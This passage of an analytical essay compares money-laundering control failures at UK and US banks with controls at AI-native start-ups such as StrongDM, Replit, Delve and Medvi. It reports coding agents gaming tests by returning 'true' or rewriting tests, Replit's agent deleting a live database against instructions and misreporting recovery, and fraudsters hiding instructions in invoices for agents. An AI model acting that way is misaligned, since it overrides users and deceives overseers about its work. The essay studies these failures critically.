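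Automation made the problem worse in two ways. The monitoring system recorded cash paid in at the cash centres as cheques, so it never applied its cash rules to those deposits. NatWest also re-rated its business customers in bulk in 2013, using industry codes it had just revised. Fowler Oldfield's rating fell from high risk to low that December, a month after the large cash deposits began. The bank could not establish exactly how this happened, but the firm's industry had been changed from precious metals to the wholesale of metals. The data clean-up overturned a judgement that people had made about this customer, and no one had to approve the change.

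Money was not the main constraint, since NatWest's parent group authorised £700 million of spending on its money-laundering controls between 2010 and 2015. The consultancy KPMG told it in 2011 that the software did not treat high-risk customers differently, but specific rules for them were not introduced until 2016. Cockerill accepted that the overall design of the controls followed industry guidance, so in the PCAOB's terms much of the failure was a deficiency in operation. The software also mistook cash for cheques, which was a deficiency in design.

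The fine is a poor measure of how bad NatWest's controls were compared with Monzo's, because the court calculated it differently. Cockerill started with the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield had paid in during the period of the charges and took off 40% because the bank had not laundered the money itself. She doubled the result, added 15% as a deterrent and took off a third for the guilty plea. The FCA's usual formula starts from the bank's revenue. NatWest had earned only about £460,000 from Fowler Oldfield, after adjusting for inflation, and lost money on it overall because of an unpaid loan.

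Barclays also held an account for another gold company, which received £46.8 million from Fowler Oldfield in just over a year. Barclays did not properly reconsider the risk even after it learned that police had raided both companies, and the FCA fined it £39.3 million in July 2025. On the same day, the FCA fined Barclays's UK retail bank £3.1 million over its dealings with WealthTek, a wealth manager. Staff had opened an account for WealthTek to hold its clients' money without checking the FCA's public register, which would have shown that the firm had no permission to hold client money.

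### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the US arm of a large Canadian bank, had more than 10 million customers and 1,100 branches. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with four US authorities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Its monitoring software covered only 8% of transactions by number between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the criminal charges in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). The transactions it missed were worth about $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

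TD had installed the software in 2008 with some of the vendor's standard rules. This setup left out most cheques and nearly all domestic electronic transfers, the kind that US employers use to pay wages. Staff proposed a rule for these transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

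Some of the rules that TD did apply were ineffective. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a phone payment service, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules written for bank wires. One rule raised an alert when a customer received at least $10,000 within five business days, and the other when a customer sent $9,000. But TD limited Zelle payments to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a launderer could almost never trigger either rule. TD then told its main regulator that it was monitoring Zelle. Like Starling's sanctions check, these rules produced almost no alerts because of how the bank had set them up.

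Cost limits explain more of the weakness in controls at TD than at NatWest. Senior executives at TD expected every department to keep its budget flat each year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26%. The head of these controls and the officer responsible for the US bank both listed staying within the flat budget among their achievements. When staff asked for a rule designed for Zelle, managers replied that new rules were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

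Old technology was also an obstacle. TD had planned to finish upgrading its monitoring software in October 2017, but the upgrade took until December 2019, and the bank froze changes to its monitoring rules in the meantime. It then decided to replace the software and froze most changes again. The new system only began to come into use in August 2024. FinCEN treats the technology problems as a result of TD's failure to give the upgrade enough money and staff. TD also didn't do enough manual monitoring to compensate while it waited.

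Branch staff at TD recognised that a customer, Da Ying Sze, whom they knew as David, was laundering money. He moved about $474 million through the bank, often by bringing in cash for accounts in other people's names. In February 2021 an employee who had seen more than $1 million of cash turned into bank cheques in one day asked how this was not money laundering. A back-office colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". A store manager had already told his supervisors that his tellers were uncomfortable handling the transactions.

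The team that received these warnings was short of staff. To reduce their number, a manager in August 2020 allowed the team to tell branches to stop reporting a customer they had already reported, unless the behaviour changed or went on for more than 60 days. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. Separate reports named Sze's companies among the biggest buyers of bank cheques. These went only to the officer responsible for the US controls, who did not read them closely because she assumed that other executives also received them.

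Criminals could also bribe the employees who served as human checkpoints. Sze gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. Five other employees opened accounts for launderers who withdrew about $39 million from cash machines in Colombia. TD's policy limited each business account to 15 debit cards, but the software did not enforce the limit, and one laundering group obtained as many as 46 cards for a single account. A simple automatic block would have been a better control here than a cashier, because it cannot be bribed.

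### Nationwide's missing questions

Nationwide, a building society (a lender that its customers own), had about 18 million customers in 2021. The FCA fined it £44.1 million in December 2025 for failings between October 2016 and July 2021. Monzo had several of the same failings between October 2018 and June 2022. Both firms automatically gave most customers a standard risk rating, a practice the FCA had already criticised in a 2015 letter.

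In 2020 Nationwide rated just over 2,000 customers as high risk, about one in 9,000. After improving its method, it identified more than 18,000 who might be high risk. It began collecting fuller information in July 2019, but only from new customers and existing ones who wanted another product. This covered 5% of its customers in the year to March 2020. A digital bank that adds a question to its app also lacks answers from existing customers, but an older institution has many more such customers, some of whom joined when the law required less information.

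Nationwide offered no current account for businesses and did not allow customers to use personal accounts for business. In October 2016 its internal auditors, the third line of defence, estimated that about 2,700 accounts were breaking this rule, and noted that staff knew about the practice and tolerated it. A project team warned in 2017 that Nationwide could not yet investigate such accounts. Despite these warnings, managers accepted the risk until they could launch a business account, and kept renewing that decision until they abandoned the launch around April 2020. Nationwide eventually identified about 16,000 accounts for closure.

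For example, one customer made fraudulent claims during the pandemic on the government's furlough scheme, which helped employers pay staff who could not work. The tax authority paid £1.35 million into the customer's personal account over 13 months and then £26.01 million in eight days. None of the addresses the customer had given was a home, and nearly 60,000 companies were linked to one of them.

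Nationwide's staff reported the customer internally in July 2020, and a reviewer decided the activity was not suspicious. Internal auditors reported the customer again in December, and in January 2021 Nationwide alerted the authorities but left the account open. When call-centre staff raised a further concern in March, the investigators took no action because an internal rule did not require them to repeat a report within three months. TD's branches received a similar instruction. Both banks wanted to spare investigators duplicate reports, but a customer reported separately by several people is usually more suspicious than one reported by a single person.

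Nationwide's software ran only once a month, so a payment on the first day of a month would produce an alert about 30 days later. Investigators then had up to 20 working days to look at it, so almost two months could pass between the payment and the review. The tax authority discovered the £26 million fraud before the software raised an alert. The authority recovered most of the money, but about £800,000 is still missing.

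Nationwide paid for improvements, though not always in time. A second phase of its risk-rating project, which would have connected customers' details to the monitoring software, got no funding. In 2019 consultants rated the monitoring at stage two of five for technical and operational maturity, and comparable institutions at stage four. This comparison matters because it applied one scale to several institutions, which regulators' penalty notices do not. It also suggests that Nationwide's monitoring was worse than that of most of its established rivals.

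### Metro Bank, a new bank with branches

Metro Bank opened in 2010 but worked largely like an older bank, growing by building branches. The FCA fined it £16.7 million in November 2024. Its monitoring system had missed more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, about 6% of its transactions by number and 7.6% by value, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*.

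Metro kept its records in one system and sent copies to its monitoring software. Payments made on the day a customer opened an account, and any later ones until the bank updated the account's record, never reached the software. The software also rejected records with missing details and put them in a folder that nobody was assigned to review. Metro did not regularly compare the two systems, and it took more than three years to find the fault affecting new accounts. It could not name anyone who had been responsible for ensuring the data was complete.

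Junior employees noticed the rejected records and tried to tell senior staff. An internal working group deleted the problem from its minutes because it seemed unsubstantiated, so nobody tracked it. The warnings failed much as they had at NatWest and TD, although Metro was only a few years old. Like Knight Capital, Metro also had no control that compared what went into a system with what came out. A daily count of transactions in each system would have revealed the gap on the first day.

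Metro's case suggests that a bank's age matters less than whether someone tests the software. TD, an old bank, left 92% of its transactions unmonitored and Metro left 6%, though TD did so mostly by choice and Metro by mistake.

### The UK fines compared

According to Vixio's *FCA's £21m Monzo Fine Emphasises That Growth Must Be Responsible* (2025), the FCA said that Monzo's fine in July 2025 was the tenth it had imposed on a bank over financial crime controls in four years. Vixio does not name the other nine, but based on the FCA's published penalties since mid-2021, the ten are probably the first ten in the table below. The FCA's own list may differ slightly. For example, it may leave out Credit Suisse, which was fined over its checks on loans to Mozambique rather than on ordinary accounts. NatWest is separate because a court set its fine, and the last two fines came after Monzo's.

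| Bank and year of fine | Type | Customers (rounded) | Length of failure | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2021 | Investment bank | No ordinary retail customers | 3.5 years | £147.2m |
| HSBC, 2021 | Large traditional | 15 million | 8 years | £63.9m |
| Ghana International Bank, 2022 | Small specialist | Few | 5 years | £5.8m |
| Gatehouse Bank, 2022 | Small specialist | Few | 3 years | £1.6m |
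| Santander UK, 2022 | Large traditional | 14 million | 4.8 years | £107.8m |
| Guaranty Trust Bank (UK), 2023 | Small specialist | Few | 4.8 years | £7.7m |
| Al Rayan Bank, 2023 | Small specialist | 0.1 million | 2.7 years | £4.0m |
| Starling, 2024 | Digital | 4 million | 5.5 years | £29.0m |
| Metro Bank, 2024 | New, with branches | 3 million | 4.5 years | £16.7m |
| Monzo, 2025 | Digital | 12 million | 3.8 years | £21.1m |
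| *NatWest, 2021 (court)* | Large traditional | 19 million | 3.6 years | £264.8m |
| *Barclays, 2025* | Large traditional | 20 million | Two separate cases | £42.4m |
| *Nationwide, 2025* | Large traditional | 18 million | 4.8 years | £44.1m |

Only two of the ten were digital banks, but six were new by age, because Al Rayan, Gatehouse, Guaranty Trust's UK bank and Metro also started after 2000. The small specialist banks mostly served particular communities or foreign clients, and some failed to check wealthy or politically connected customers. They had few customers and plenty of personal contact, so speed and automation do not explain their failures.

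The fairest simple comparison is between the digital banks and the six largest traditional retail institutions: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, Santander and Nationwide. All of these traditional institutions except Lloyds had received a fine by the end of 2025. The number of digital banks is less certain, but there were at most 11, because the six in the FCA's 2021 review made up over half of the relevant firms.

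| July 2021 to December 2025 | Six large traditional institutions | Digital banks |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions fined | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 to 11 |
| Share fined | 83% | 18% to 33% |
| Customers | About 110 million | About 16 million |
| Institutions fined per million customers | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| Total fines per customer | £4.75 | £3.13 |

The traditional institutions look worse by share of firms, but the digital banks look almost three times as bad per customer. The customer figure for digital banks covers only Monzo and Starling, and including several million customers at other digital banks would lower their rate to about 0.1. Total fines per customer are lower for the digital banks, but the NatWest fine accounts for half of the traditional institutions' total. Without it, the traditional institutions' figure falls to about £2.35 per customer.

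Seven fined institutions are too few to settle the question. If each fine had gone to a bank chosen at random in proportion to its share of the 126 million customers, digital banks would have received two or more of the seven fines 22% of the time, so the gap per customer could easily be chance. Using the two fined digital banks' customer numbers from 2022 and 2023, when their failures were ending, the figure is 10%. The gap in the share of firms fined is no more conclusive. Chance would produce one at least as large about 2% of the time if there were 11 digital banks, but 12% of the time if there were six.

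The fines also cover different years. NatWest's failures ended in June 2016, before Monzo had a banking licence, and HSBC's began in 2010. Of the table's fines on traditional institutions, only Nationwide's covers a period entirely within the digital banks' lifetime. Monzo was in breach for 45 of its first 63 months with full permissions. The same calculation is not possible for the older banks because their first years are too far in the past.

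Future fines may change this comparison. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 75 of the FCA's 130 open enforcement cases in data from July 2025 concerned financial crime. The FCA does not name most firms under investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how many are new.

No published study seems to compare rates of compliance failure at new and old banks, such as failures per account opened or per control an examiner tested. The FCA is well placed to make this comparison. It collects a yearly financial crime return from banks, which includes how many high-risk customers they have, and it could send the same set of invented applicants to each bank and count how many got an account.

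### Small US banks and the fintechs they served

Many new financial companies in the United States operate without their own banking licence by partnering with a small chartered bank. The bank holds the customers' deposits, while the fintech runs the app, finds the customers and often checks who they are. The bank earns fees and gains deposits nationwide without building branches. Small banks are attractive partners because US law caps the debit-card fees of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and the fintech usually takes a share of the higher fees that smaller banks can charge.

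Like a broker that gave trading firms sponsored access, the small bank remains legally responsible for customer due diligence even if the fintech carries it out. Many of these banks had served one town or region for decades and then took on hundreds of thousands of customers whom their own staff had never dealt with.

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data company, calculated that these partner banks received 13.5% of the severe enforcement actions that US federal bank regulators issued in 2023. Estimates of the number of partner banks vary, but if there were 100 to 150 among about 4,600 US banks, they made up 2% to 3% of the total and were about four to six times as likely as the average bank to receive a severe action.

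That is the closest thing to a rate, and it compares established banks that relied on new firms with established banks that mostly did not. But any count of penalties depends on where regulators look, and they had begun to pay special attention to partner banks. Some of the actions may also have concerned matters unrelated to fintechs, such as bad loans.

Some banks put another company between themselves and the fintechs. Synapse, a San Francisco start-up, connected several small banks, including Evolve Bank & Trust in Tennessee and Arkansas, to dozens of fintechs. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person.

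This removed an ordinary detective control. The furniture maker's employee could compare the company's books with the bank statement because each came from a different source. A partner bank could see the total in a pooled account, but only Synapse's ledger showed whose money it was. If the bank held $10 million and the ledger showed $11 million owed to customers, the bank would know there was an error but not whose balance was wrong. It needed its own copy of the individual balances, checked every day.

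Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, after a dispute with Evolve, it cut off the bank's access to its system, and Evolve froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the bankruptcy trustee and a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reported that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The banks and Synapse disagreed about where the missing money had gone, and the ledgers were too inconsistent for anyone to trace it quickly.

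Many of these customers had believed that the government insured their money, but FDIC insurance pays out only when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks holding pooled accounts of this kind keep records of each customer's balance and reconcile them every business day. Banks could still hire another company to maintain the records, but would need direct and continuous access to them, even if that company went bankrupt.

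## Start-ups that let AI agents do the work, 2023 to 2026

Small US banks relied on fintechs and middlemen such as Synapse to check customers and keep records, but people still wrote and read most of the software involved. Since 2023 some teams have handed that work to AI agents, which use tools such as a code editor or a payment system to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some have also stopped people from reviewing software changes, one of the few human checks that remained after earlier automation.

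### How StrongDM ships code that nobody reads

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can access a company's databases and servers. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed an AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) published the team's two main rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. Because the team was formed inside an existing company, its work is an example of an AI-native process rather than an AI-native firm.

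McCarthy dates the idea to late 2024. Before then, an AI model that worked on a program for a long time piled up mistakes until the program collapsed. With a version of Claude 3.5 that Anthropic released in October, he writes, long jobs began to improve the program instead.

Suppose, for example, that the team wants its software to give a contractor access to one database for a week. An engineer writes a detailed specification of what the feature must do. Coding agents then write, run and correct the program without a person reading the code.

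The agents need a way to check whether the program works. McCarthy's team began with ordinary tests, short pieces of code that check a result, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its faulty code, because the tests were stored alongside the program.

The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. In the example, the contractor asks on Slack for access to the database, a manager agrees, and the contractor uses it for a week and then tries to get in on the eighth day. The team often stores scenarios outside the program's files, where the coding agents cannot see them.

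To run these scenarios safely, the team had agents build working copies of Slack, the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira and three Google office products. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor also required each copy to work with the standard software that programmers use to connect to the real service, which gave the team a check that its own agents had not written. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

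An AI model then judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. The share of satisfactory runs, called the satisfaction score, replaced pass or fail partly because the software often contains AI and does not behave the same way every time. If the results are not good enough, the agents revise the code and run the scenarios again.

This is a preventive control, and it separates duties more strictly than many human teams do, since programmers often write the tests for their own code. But the separation can weaken if the agents keep revising until the score rises, because each new score reveals a little about the hidden scenarios. After many rounds, a high score may mean only that the code suits those scenarios. A team can guard against this by saving some scenarios for a final run.

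An average score can also hide the most serious failures. If 9,950 of 10,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 99.5% whether the other 50 merely loaded a page slowly or still let the contractor into the database on the eighth day, which is the main thing the product is meant to prevent. A firm could refuse to release code that fails certain scenarios even once, but McCarthy does not describe such a rule. He also does not publish a minimum score, a defect rate or a procedure for approving changes to the scenarios.

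The volume of testing is an advantage. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the scenarios resemble real use and the AI judge detects every failure. If the judge misses 60% of failures, that upper limit rises to about 0.25%. If it always misses a particular kind of failure, more runs will not reveal that kind.

This method is expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Willison estimates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, or about $720,000 a year for a team of three, and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Because a start-up can drop code review at no cost but must pay for the copies and test runs that are supposed to replace it, some imitators will probably drop the review without building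 the replacement, much as some brokers dropped their pre-trade checks instead of buying faster hardware.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, visited the team in October 2025 as an invited guest and saw the copies and simulated users working. He reports no test of whether the resulting code was secure. He was surprised that a team would choose security software for this experiment.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product meant to prove that a verified person had authorised an AI agent's action. It uses StrongDM ID, an identity service that StrongDM's *Factory* lists among the AI team's own products. So the team that abolished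 human code review supplied part of a system for human approval. These positions are compatible, because a person can't usefully read code at the speed agents write it but can approve an occasional important action. The broker that paused before selling off a customer's positions had also chosen to keep human approval for important actions.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

Two days after McCarthy's article, a legal commentator objected to the method in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), arguing that software law assumes someone looked at the work. If an access system fails because of an error no one saw, the blame might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

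This is less of a puzzle for customers than for the people inside the firm. A customer can usually hold the seller to the contract without knowing who made the mistake. The FCA likewise fined Starling, the bank itself, for its faulty sanctions screening. The commentator also writes that no human wrote the tests, but reports that people at StrongDM choose and maintain the scenarios. Those people are responsible for what the scenarios leave out.

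Deciding how much the seller owes is harder. Software contracts commonly disclaim most liability, and the commentator points out that contracts for AI-built products use nearly the same wording as those for products that people wrote and reviewed line by line. A vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores and the range of its scenarios. The commentator knew of no vendor that did, and thought that investors would see such a warranty as extra liability and that insurers had no category for pricing the risk.

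Prickett (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that insurers now expect multi-million-dollar claims if people sue AI developers over harm their systems cause. Recent cases of AI systems hacking other companies have also raised concern about the firms that use such systems. An insurer that asked about a very small company's checks before setting a premium would give it some of the outside scrutiny it otherwise lacks.

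Customers also have trouble judging the checks. A truthful vendor would tell them that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it against copies of outside services, and that the score was high enough. Stanford Law School's commentator argues that no audit method or industry standard lets a buyer decide whether that is acceptable. By contrast, an auditor can test a two-person approval by sampling payments and looking for evidence that both people did their work.

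The commentator accepts that agents may write better code than people, but worries more that when the code fails, nobody may understand why, because the staff stopped reading it years earlier. StrongDM partly addresses this with CXDB, which stores the agents' conversations and tool results so that nobody can alter them afterwards. An investigator could use it to trace what the agents did, but would still need the skill to see what was wrong. Repairs can also go badly when people wrote the code. Knight Capital's programmers had written its router, and its staff still made the fault worse while trying to fix it.

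### Segregation of duties with two people

A start-up might have two founders and three agents, one to match invoices with orders, one to approve payments, and one to compare the bank statement with the books. If one founder holds the administrator's password for all three, that founder can start, approve and record a payment by changing the agents' instructions, even though on paper the firm separates these duties as well as the furniture maker does. An assessment of how well such a firm separates duties should therefore count the people who can change the agents rather than the agents themselves.

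Segregation of duties works against theft partly because a human colleague has something to lose by helping. *AI agent agency*, a position paper on AI systems as legal agents, argues that they have no reputation or instinct for self-preservation, so liability cannot deter them. An agent may still refuse to approve a suspicious payment, but the founder can change its instructions or replace it. On the other hand, an agent would gain nothing from gift cards like those TD's branch staff accepted, though it may be easier to deceive than a person, for example with instructions a fraudster has hidden in an invoice.

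A two-person firm can avoid much of this problem by placing some controls outside its own systems. Its bank can require both founders to approve any payment above a limit, such as $5,000. If the firm makes 1,000 payments a month and 30 exceed the limit, the founders have one or two to examine each working day, few enough to examine properly. Neither founder alone, nor any agent, should be able to change the limit. An outside bookkeeper can compare the bank statement with the books, using a login that the founders' agents do not share. GAO recommends substitute controls of this kind to small offices.

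These measures protect the founders from each other and from outsiders. They do little if both founders want to break a rule, because there is no compliance officer or internal auditor to object. Managers at a large firm can also override its controls, but they usually have to involve more people, any of whom might refuse or report them.

### Whether two agents count as two reviewers

Agents could still help with honest mistakes, which are the other reason for having a second person. Suppose Ann and Ben both review the same work, which contains 1,000 errors, and each misses 10% of them. Ann misses 100. If Ben's mistakes are unrelated to hers, he misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of all the errors get through. But if Ben learned the job from Ann and tends to overlook the same things, he might miss 60 of them, and 6% get through.

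Testing Ben by himself would not reveal the difference, because he misses 100 of the 1,000 errors in both cases. When he resembles Ann, he misses 60 errors that she also missed and 40 of the 900 that she caught. Cara misses 30% of errors, but for reasons unrelated to Ann's, so she would be a better partner for Ann than that version of Ben.

| Who reviews after Ann | Errors missed when working alone | Errors that get past both |
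|---|---|---|
| Ben, if his mistakes are unrelated to Ann's | 100 of 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| Ben, if he tends to miss what Ann misses | 100 of 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| Cara, less careful, with unrelated mistakes | 300 of 1,000 | 30 (3%) |

Two agents built on the same AI model are probably closer to Ann and the Ben who learned from her. They had the same training, so they are likely to share misunderstandings. If the model reads "€1.250" on a German invoice as one euro and 25 cents instead of 1,250 euros, a second copy will probably make the same mistake. But some of a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, and a second copy can catch those. It can catch more if it has different information, such as the purchase order.

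The Stanford commentator makes this argument about StrongDM, where AI models both write and judge the code, but doesn't measure how many errors the models share. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agents prevents cheating, but it doesn't help if the judge has the same misunderstanding as the coder. Using models from different companies should reduce the shared errors, though perhaps not by much, because their developers train them on a lot of the same text.

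A firm can measure the overlap between its own agents' misses by planting known errors and counting how many get past both agents. It needs to plant many. If the first agent misses 10% of 1,000 planted errors, the second agent's results on those 100 would estimate its miss rate on such errors to within about ten percentage points. With only 100 planted errors, the estimate would be based on about ten.

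Two agents running on the same model should therefore count as a stronger check than one reviewer but a weaker one than two independent reviewers. A software rule that rejects any invoice whose total differs from the order would catch the €1.250 mistake every time, and it would be more independent and much cheaper than another copy of the model.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's tools let people create software by describing it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out Replit's AI agent, reported that the agent had deleted his project's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make changes. He also said the agent had wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases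 from live ones automatically.

Lemkin's instruction not to change anything was not an effective preventive control because the agent could ignore it. A permission setting that blocked changes to the live database would have worked regardless of what the agent did. The agent's power to delete live data was a deficiency in design, which Replit could fix without making the agent more capable.

Replit was founded in 2016 and added an agent to an existing product, so it is a young company but not one built around agents. Coding agents have since improved a great deal, and a current one may be less likely to delete a database by mistake, but any agent with permission to delete it can still do so.

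### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 to start Delve, which sells compliance software they marketed as AI-native. Delve helps other firms, many of them start-ups, obtain a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Large customers often ask for one before they buy. Investors had valued Delve at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in The Tech, the university's student newspaper.

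In March 2026 an anonymous customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms simply signed them. The customer also alleged that Delve supplied invented minutes of board meetings and published web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. Two audit firms had allegedly handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. Leaked data supported the allegations, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), which adds that some conclusions allegedly existed before the audit period had ended.

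If this is true, Delve broke segregation of duties between companies, because it both helped clients build their controls and wrote the conclusion on whether those controls worked. Neither a client nor its customers would have learned anything from the auditor's signature.

Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports, and that its board minutes and policies are templates for clients to edit. But by its own description, a draft report exists before the auditors test anything. Such drafts are not improper in themselves, since much of a report describes the client's systems, but a careless auditor could easily turn one into a finished opinion.

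Kaushik admitted more in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free new audits and stopped all automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik still denied fabricating anything and described the anonymous author as a malicious attacker who had bought the product under false pretences to steal data. Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. The Tech's April account mentions no finding by any court or regulator.

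Delve may also be a poor example of an AI-built firm. DeepDelver complained that the product contained hardly any AI and consisted mostly of forms and requests for screenshots. Kaushik answered that the product ran more than 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, the case is about ordinary rubber-stamping by a company that advertised AI, and has little to do with agents replacing people.

The Delve case matters more for what it suggests about Delve's clients, which the company said numbered more than 1,700. DeepDelver admits that the author's own firm adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Its staff had to complete security training and background checks, but a few of their laptops lacked the disk encryption that the policies presumably promised. This is one firm's anonymous admission, but it shows how a start-up can have a full set of written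 rules and few working controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, all young AI companies, announced moves to rival compliance platforms, though leaving a supplier is not evidence that their own security was weak.

### Medvi's two employees

Medvi, a telehealth company in Los Angeles, sells weight-loss drugs online and had two full-time employees in April 2026, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. The New York Times reported that the company expected sales of $1.8 billion that year. Gallagher used several AI services to build the business and also hired contractors and agencies. Two outside companies handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance (Buntz, 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*).

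The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent Medvi a warning letter in February. The agency concluded that the website falsely suggested that Medvi made its drugs itself, and that phrases such as "same active ingredient" as Ozempic falsely implied FDA approval. No court had tested these conclusions. Medvi replied in April that the website belonged to a marketing affiliate and that Medvi had never received a letter, but the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi by name.

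Gallagher admitted that Medvi's first website had shown AI-generated photographs and weight-loss pictures with swapped faces. Journalists found more than 5,000 active Medvi ads on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors who apparently did not exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates placed perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising and that the company worked to take down misleading ads when it found them. The number of active ads fell to about 2,800 after the reporters asked about them, which suggests that many could have been removed earlier.

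Two employees could not easily have checked so many advertisements. Checking 5,000 at one minute each would take 83 hours, and AI had made new ones cheap to produce. Software could have first compared each doctor's name with the public registers of licensed physicians. But a shortage of staff was not the only problem. Gallagher publicly defended the invented doctors as no different from ordinary stock photographs, and a compliance officer working for him might not have changed his mind.

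Medvi outsourced compliance but still faced legal and data-security risks. A class action filed in California in March 2026 alleges that it benefited from illegal marketing emails that affiliates sent to at least 100,000 people. Medvi had also failed to respond to an earlier federal lawsuit under a telephone-marketing law. The court noted the default, and the plaintiff then dropped the case. OpenLoop Health, one of Medvi's two main suppliers, suffered a data breach in January 2026 and confirmed that it had affected at least 68,160 people in Texas.

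Older and larger companies have received the same kind of letter. The FDA sent 30 to telehealth firms in early March 2026 over their marketing of similar drugs, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance*. Hims & Hers, a listed company with far more staff, received one in September 2025, according to the diabetes news service Close Concerns. The letters alone are therefore not evidence that AI-built firms advertise less honestly than their competitors. The pages of invented doctors are more unusual, but journalists examined Medvi especially closely after the New York Times profile.

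### The case for checks written as code

Scandals are poor evidence about firms whose automated checks work. A program can check every transaction, while people, including auditors, usually check a sample. If 100 of a firm's 10,000 payments are wrong, an auditor who tests 25 at random has a 22% chance of finding at least one of them. An automated rule that detects the error will find all 100, and running it again the next month costs almost nothing. A two-person firm can therefore afford checks that would once have required many clerks.

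The older cases give some evidence that this works in practice. Square and Intuit could compare pandemic loan applications with records they already held, and did better than most banks. Starling eventually stopped breaching its ban after it automated its daily checks, though a regulator was also watching the results. Code can check only the transactions that reach it, and at TD and Metro Bank many did not.

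AI agents can read a contract or an email that a fixed rule in older software cannot interpret. They can also rehearse failures, as StrongDM's agents do on its copies. A rehearsal might have shown that Replit's agent could delete a live database. It would have saved Knight Capital only if the copy had included the technician's installation mistake.

Software can produce complete logs more easily than people, who seldom write down why they approved something. CXDB, for example, stores what StrongDM's agents did and the results their tools returned. With such a record, a firm can replay a decision and find the instruction that caused it. The record can prevent a loss only if a person or another program reads it in time.

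A new firm also starts without inherited exceptions or leftover code like Knight's Power Peg function. This advantage can be brief. Starling's faulty sanctions setting dated from only about a year after it received its licence. An AI-native firm that rewrites its software every few weeks could clear out old code much more often, but each rewrite could also drop a check that nobody wrote into the specification.

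## AI developers' safety frameworks and stock-market filings

Start-ups such as Medvi disclose little about their controls, but the companies that develop the most capable AI models disclose more, because many have published safety policies and some sell shares to the public. These companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as AI developers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had auditors and compliance departments long before they released a chatbot. A company founded to build AI is not necessarily AI-native, since people may still do its work, but developers now use their own models for a growing share of that work.

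### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will find and limit catastrophic risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. These frameworks have since gained some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

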